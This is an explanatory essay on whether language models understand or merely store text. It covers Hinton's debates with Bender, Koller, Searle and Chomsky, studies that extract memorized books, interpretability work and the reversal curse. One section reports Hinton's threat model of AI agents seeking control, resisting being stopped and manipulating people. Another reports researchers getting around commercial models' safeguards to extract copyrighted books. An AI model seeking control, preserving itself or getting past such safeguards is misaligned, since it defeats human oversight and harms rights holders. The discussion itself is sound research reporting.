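In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller define meaning as the relation between linguistic form and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn this relation. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns and begins to impersonate one of them. Its small talk is convincing, but when the other person is facing a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot help because it does not know what the words refer to.

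Hinton rejects the distinction behind this argument. In the Edinburgh interview he complained of critics who say that neural networks only use statistical correlations, "as if statistical correlations aren't understanding". The family-trees network is a good example for him because it recovered the three generations from form alone. Bender and Koller could answer that it recovered only a pattern. Nothing in its weights connects a generation with birth or age, and it would have learned the same weights if the names had stood for departments in a company with the same structure. Hinton thinks a word's meaning is its place in such a pattern, if the pattern is rich enough. They therefore disagree about whether meaning also requires a connection to the world, and the network's results cannot settle that. Current models also complicate the objection because they can give sensible advice about bears.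 Many of them learn from images too, so Bender and Koller's argument about training on form alone no longer covers those models.

John Searle's objection in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) applies regardless of the training data. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. The man's written answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. The usual reply, which fits Hinton's position, is that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man does not, just as a person understands English even though no single neuron does. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rulebook and do everything in his head and still not understand Chinese. He also denied that simulating the brain's neurons would produce understanding.

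In Edinburgh, Hinton recalled that symbolic AI researchers in the 1970s took it as proof of understanding when Terry Winograd's program could follow instructions to move simulated blocks. He objected that people who deny that neural networks understand no longer accept this kind of evidence. This is a fair charge of inconsistency against anyone who accepted it for Winograd's program. It doesn't apply to Searle, who did not accept it and named the program among those his argument covered.

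Part of this dispute is about consciousness. Hinton also believes that language models can have subjective experience, and in Toronto he described them as "quite close" to humans in consciousness. Nick Frosst, a former student of his who co-founded the AI company Cohere, called them "more conscious than a rock and less conscious than a tree". The family-trees network is not relevant to this question, because Hinton doesn't mention experience when he explains how the network turns words into features.

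Hinton's disagreement with the linguist Noam Chomsky predates the network. Before graduate school, Hinton worked on a project that recorded young children at home to test Chomsky's view that language is largely innate. He then planned a thesis on a program called LUDWIG, for "Language Understanding Device Without Innate Grammar". Chomsky argues that because humans learn language from "just minimal stimulation", they must have "extremely rich structure for language" (quoted in Wegner 2024, *Hinton vs Chomsky*). In an interview with Mounk, *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, Hinton replied that large language models "start off with no innate knowledge of language" and end up knowing grammar extremely well.

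The models show that a learner can acquire grammar without innate knowledge of it, but not that children learn this way. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while GPT-3 trained on about 3,000 times as many tokens. Chomsky's argument is about learning from little data, so this gap matters for any claim that models and people learn alike, though less for the claim that they understand alike once they have learned. Hinton himself stresses how differently the two acquire knowledge, since copies of a digital model can pool what they learn by averaging their weights.

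Gary Marcus has shifted his criticism from the training space to what he calls world models. In essays in 2025 he argued that language models lack stable internal records of the things in a situation that they can update as the situation changes. In chess, for example, a model may recite the rules correctly and then make an illegal move. Hinton's comparison with John Dean does not help much here, because the error concerns the current board rather than a distant memory. His better answer, from the Hobart talk, is that models can reason about their beliefs, look for contradictions and learn from them, and he thinks this has already begun. The two men differ partly over how reliable a system must be before it counts as understanding, so better performance could narrow their disagreement, though it could not narrow Hinton's disagreement with Searle.

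### The part the argument plays in Hinton's warnings

Hinton said in the Edinburgh interview that when he left Google, he chose to concentrate on the danger that AI could wipe out humanity, because people already recognized the other risks. Many dismissed this one as science fiction because the systems "were just stochastic parrots and didn't understand anything". The phrase comes from a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who meant that a language model strings words together according to probability, without reference to meaning. Hinton thought this view "deeply wrong". It is hard to see how a model could outwit anyone if it can only recombine what it has read, so he begins his case for the danger by arguing that models do more than that.

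The warning rests on other premises. Hinton expects developers to build agents that can set their own subgoals. Such an agent would soon try to gain more control, because control helps with almost any goal, and in Hobart he added that it would also try to stay in operation. Once these systems are more capable than people, he said in Las Vegas, "it's not going to be hard for them to get control". Each step requires a system that can plan, persuade and cope with new situations, but the system's words need not have meaning in Bender and Koller's sense, nor must it understand in Searle's. If the man in Searle's room followed a good enough rulebook, he could talk someone into handing over a password without knowing what he had written.

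Robert Wright makes a similar case in *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983* (2026). He reports that GPT-3 correctly answered 40% of a set of questions about other people's mental states, while GPT-4 correctly answered 95%. He worries that such an ability could help AI systems manipulate people.

Conversely, someone can agree that the models understand and still think the danger is small. Hinton's disagreement with Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, is about whether people will be able to control superintelligent systems. As Hinton describes it, LeCun expects that they will, because people will have built the systems. Frosst agreed in Toronto that safety is important but disputed the extent and nature of the risks.

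Hinton's most recent warnings are also about what AI could do. In November 2026 he told the *Guardian* that it could cause a large-scale incident that year or the next, such as a temporary blackout of financial or power systems (Booth, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton*). A month earlier he had joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI (Constantin, 2026, *'We're creating alien beings'*). These warnings require only the part of his argument that says language models can go beyond the text they learned from.

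## What tests of today's models show about stored text and learned features

The factual part of Hinton's claim is that language models hold features and not text. Researchers can test this by trying to extract training text from a model and by looking inside it for features that affect its answers. Since 2025, they have found that some models can reproduce whole books nearly word for word, and that models of the same kind answer questions using concepts that appear in neither the question nor the answer.

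### Whole books in the weights

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorization, where a model's weights contain training text, from extraction, where that text appears in the model's output. If a model reproduces a long enough passage of its training text, its weights must contain that passage in some form. But a model can also memorize text that nobody manages to extract.

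Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the book's next 50. This probability is the product of the 50 token probabilities, so it is normally tiny. Even if every token had a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole passage would be only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, and repeated the test every ten characters through each book.

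Most of the models had memorized little of most of the books. The main exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion weights. The passages that passed the test covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and passages that the model would reproduce at least half the time covered 43%. Given only "Mr. and Mrs. D" and the chapter headings, the model generated a nearly exact copy of the whole book. Yet less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel from the same training collection, passed even the loosest test. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of passages sampled at random from the collection, an average that doesn't show how much the books differ.

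Commercial models have safeguards against reciting books, but these do not remove the text from the weights. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes tests from August and September 2025 that recovered 95.8% of the same Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The researchers counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, and the longest was 9,070 words. They had to get around the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but not those of Gemini and Grok. The percentages can't be used to rank the models, because the settings differed and GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. Most attempts on other books recovered 10% or less.

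Both groups used books published after the models' training to check whether a very good predictor could produce such passages without having memorized them. Llama 3.1 70B gave every passage of one such novel a probability below 10⁻¹³%, except for the copyright notice and popular quotations. None of the four commercial models could continue the text of another such novel.

Models can sometimes reproduce short passages without having memorized them. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on Wikipedia text from its training and on later Wikipedia text. When the target was ten tokens long, the model reproduced the unseen text about 24% as often as the text it had trained on, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization at that length was ordinary prediction. Cooper makes a similar objection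 to another study's claim that models can reproduce 85–90% of a book after further training. That study counted matches of only five words, so an ordinary phrase like "two cups on the table" could qualify. The usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The 85–90% figure is therefore poor evidence of memorization, but the objection does not apply to the results for Harry Potter.

Models are much more likely to memorize a passage that is repeated in their training data. According to the survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), they rarely memorize text that occurs only a few times, and removing duplicates from the training data cut memorized output about tenfold. This helps explain why models memorize famous books and quotations so much more than obscure ones. Larger models also memorize more, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained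 beam search* (2026) found for different sizes of Llama 2. But models of similar size can differ widely. Counting only passages with a probability of at least 1%, researchers could extract 25% of Harry Potter from Llama 1 65B and 91% from the slightly larger Llama 3.1 70B, although both had trained on the book. Timing may matter too. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open model of that name, found that the most strongly memorized passages from early in training were retained better than those from later.

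Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, explain that a model's weights hold statistical relationships, which for a memorized work are strong enough to regenerate it. The model contains no file with the book in it, so Hinton is right that it doesn't store text if "storing text" means keeping a list of sentences. But a model that can regenerate 300 pages has kept the text in every sense that matters to a reader or a copyright holder, so his contrast between features and text is too sharp.

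### How much the weights can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the limit on this kind of storage. They trained transformers on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so that any improvement in prediction had to come from memorization. The amount memorized is

memorized bits = H(data) − H(data | model)

where the first term is the number of bits needed to write the data down and the second is the number still needed by someone who has the model. If a random string takes 100 bits to write down and only 40 with the model's help, the model holds 60 bits of it. As the researchers added more strings, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Giving each weight 32 binary digits of precision instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

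Other methods give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per weight for invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits for its own family of transformers. A weight's capacity evidently depends on design and training, but all three estimates fall within a factor of five of one another.

Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights that trained on 15 trillion tokens. Even at the highest estimate, 3.6 bits per weight, it could hold only about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per token, which is far too little to store all its training text. In their experiments on real text, models memorized individual examples until they reached capacity. As the amount of data grew beyond that point, the models kept less about each example and relied more on general patterns.

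A single book, however, takes up very little of a model's capacity. *The Great Gatsby* has about 271,000 characters. English carries roughly one bit of information per character, according to Shannon's experiments, so the novel needs about 271,000 bits. Morris and colleagues measured only far smaller models, but if their estimate of 3.6 bits per weight also holds for a model with 70 billion weights, the novel would use about a millionth of its capacity.

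The same weights can store text and support generalization. Training adjusts them to reduce the error in predicting the next token. The most useful changes from a sentence that occurs once are those that help with many other sentences, but when a passage occurs hundreds of times, its exact wording becomes a pattern worth learning. General knowledge also makes memorization easier, because a model that already predicts English well needs only a little extra information to settle which of the plausible words comes next.

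The family-trees network, though much smaller, raises the same question of whether it stored its answers or learned features. Specifying one of 24 people takes log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, and specifying a pair takes log₂ 276, or about 8.1. If all eight questions with two answers were among the 100 used for training, the answers come to about 490 bits. At 3.6 bits per connection, the network's 576 connections could hold about 2,070 bits, four times as much as necessary. At 0.78 bits, they could hold about 450, slightly too little. Neither rate comes from a network like Hinton's, but the comparison shows that size alone did not rule out memorizing every answer.

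### Concepts between the question and the answer

Hinton could read a feature such as generation from the weights of a single unit in the family-trees network. This rarely works in a large language model, where one unit may respond to several unrelated things. So for *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to imitate parts of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. This second network had 30 million features, only a few of them active at a time, and the researchers labelled features by looking at the text that activated them.

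They then gave Claude the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it correctly completed with "Austin". The researchers found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and that these combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin", although a model could also have memorized the whole answer. To check that Claude used the intermediate step, they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found with a similar question about Oakland. Claude then answered "Sacramento". The question had not changed, so the new answer must have come from the change in the intermediate concept.

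This is close to what Hinton meant by features interacting, and it is better evidence than he had in 1986, when he found the features but did not trace how they combined. However, the researchers also found a direct route from Dallas to Austin that worked alongside the two-step one, so the answer may have been partly memorized. They say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they published cases where it succeeded.

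Later work has extended the finding to other models. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, tested five open models with 2,400 incomplete sentences that hinted at a concept without naming it. One described the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, so the model had to infer "black hole" to reach "event horizon". The better version of their method placed the unstated concept among its ten best guesses for 54.5% of the sentences, compared with 21.7% for an earlier method. Many of the failures occurred because the search for candidates missed the right concept. When the researchers added it to the list, it reached the top ten in 80% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. Replacing the concept with a different one shifted the models' answers towards those the new concept implied.

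How reliably a swap works depends on the task and on where in the computation it happens. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examined models that work through short sequences of steps without writing them out. Replacing an early intermediate state produced the answer the new state implied in up to 90.1% of cases, but doing so near the end had almost no effect. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), researchers changed the country that a model had recognized from a picture. For a question about Canada's capital, this changed the answer from "Ottawa" to "Athens". A swap can also affect the answer without producing the right one. When the researchers changed Denmark to Jamaica for a question about airport codes, the answer went from CPH, for Copenhagen, to SIN, but the right code was KIN.

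A model can also learn a fact without being able to use it in this way. Suppose further training teaches a model that a certain person is now a citizen of Japan. The model answers correctly when asked about the person's citizenship, but when asked who is head of state in that person's country, it may still name the leader of the old country or simply answer "Japan". *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) traces many such errors to the intermediate concept. The new training had taught the model to output the word "Japan" as an answer, but not to reliably form the internal representation of Japan that the next step needed. When the researchers inserted the representation that the model forms when it reads the country's name, the two-step answers recovered.

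### Parents and children

Family relations show the same gap between stating a fact and using it. In their 2023 paper on the reversal curse, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name celebrities' parents, and it was right 79% of the time. When they asked for the child of each parent in those pairs, it was right only 33% of the time. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Pfeiffer's son. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but these results were a serious problem for the view that language models learn what "mother" means, because anyone who knows that Pfeiffer is Cruise's mother also knows that he is her son.

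Researchers have since disagreed about whether the fault lies in the transformer itself. In *RECALL* (2025), an eight-layer transformer was trained on many facts in both directions and others in only one. It scored 0 when asked to reverse the one-way facts, and the paper concludes that next-token training makes such generalization unachievable. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) reports that a transformer can generalize this way in a simplified task, where it works directly with concepts instead of names made of several tokens. The paper attributes the failure in ordinary language models to binding, meaning that they do not reliably connect a person who is the subject of one sentence with the same person as the object of another. The family-trees network had an extreme form of this problem, as the example of Cain and Abel showed.

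The closest modern counterpart to Hinton's experiment supports the more hopeful view. In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) invented 1,000 families of ten people each, with eight relations such as husband, mother and son. The training text contained all 36 facts about each of 500 families, but for each of the other 500 it left out the 12 facts about who was whose mother or father. A reader could work these out from the rest. For example, if B is A's husband and C is B's son, then B is C's father.

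The researchers trained 27 transformers with about 206 million weights each. They varied only the random starting point and the strength of weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights and which Hinton had also used. All 27 learned the training facts perfectly. With little weight decay, they consistently failed to infer the missing parents. With more, some still failed while others got nearly all of them right. The conclusion in *RECALL* is therefore too strong, since next-token training sometimes did produce the reversal. Perfect recall is also a poor guide to what a model can infer, since all 27 had learned the same facts.

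In a successful model, the researchers found that a single matrix M for each relation could tell true facts from false ones. If **s** and **o** are the vectors for two people, the score

f(**s**, **o**) = **s**ᵀM**o**

is close to 1 when the relation holds between them and close to 0 when it does not. Swapping the rows and columns of M gives the same score with the two people in reverse order, so the matrix for "husband" also serves for "wife". Multiplying the matrices for "husband" and "mother" gives one for "father", the husband of the mother. In the middle layers of the successful model, this test picked the right person more than 95% of the time, when guessing within the family would succeed a third of the time. A test based on Paccanaro and Hinton's linear relational embedding did no better than guessing. The unsuccessful model had no such structure.

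These models learned only family facts, so the result does not show that ordinary language models have the same structure. In ordinary models, the training text seems to matter a great deal. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) describes an experiment on an existing language model with 100 randomly matched pairs of names. After training on the pairs in one direction only, the model never got the reverse right. The researchers then added sentences that led from a person back to the same person, such as the statement that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice. Accuracy on the reverse questions rose to nearly 50%. The added sentences did not state any of the reversed facts, so the model must have inferred the ones it got right.

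### A proof that no one had written

All of these tests use questions with known answers. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model resolved a question without a known answer by disproving the unit distance conjecture, which the mathematician Paul Erdős proposed in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when a given number of points are placed in a plane. Four points at the corners of a unit square form four such pairs, while four points at the corners of two unit-sided equilateral triangles that share a side form five. Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The Decoder reported that month, in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning…*, that nine outside mathematicians had verified the disproof.

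The model cannot have copied this result, because nobody had found it in 80 years. The result is therefore stronger evidence than Hinton's question about the compost heap and the atom bomb. It refutes the view that language models can only repeat what they have read, although the model may well have combined methods it learned from published mathematics.

The experiment with Texas and California is better evidence than the disproof for Hinton's account of the mechanism, because a correct proof does not show which features led to it. The disproof also does not settle the argument about understanding. Someone who thinks understanding is the ability to use ideas in new ways will count it as strong evidence, but Searle would not, because the man in his room could in principle write out the same proof by following rules.
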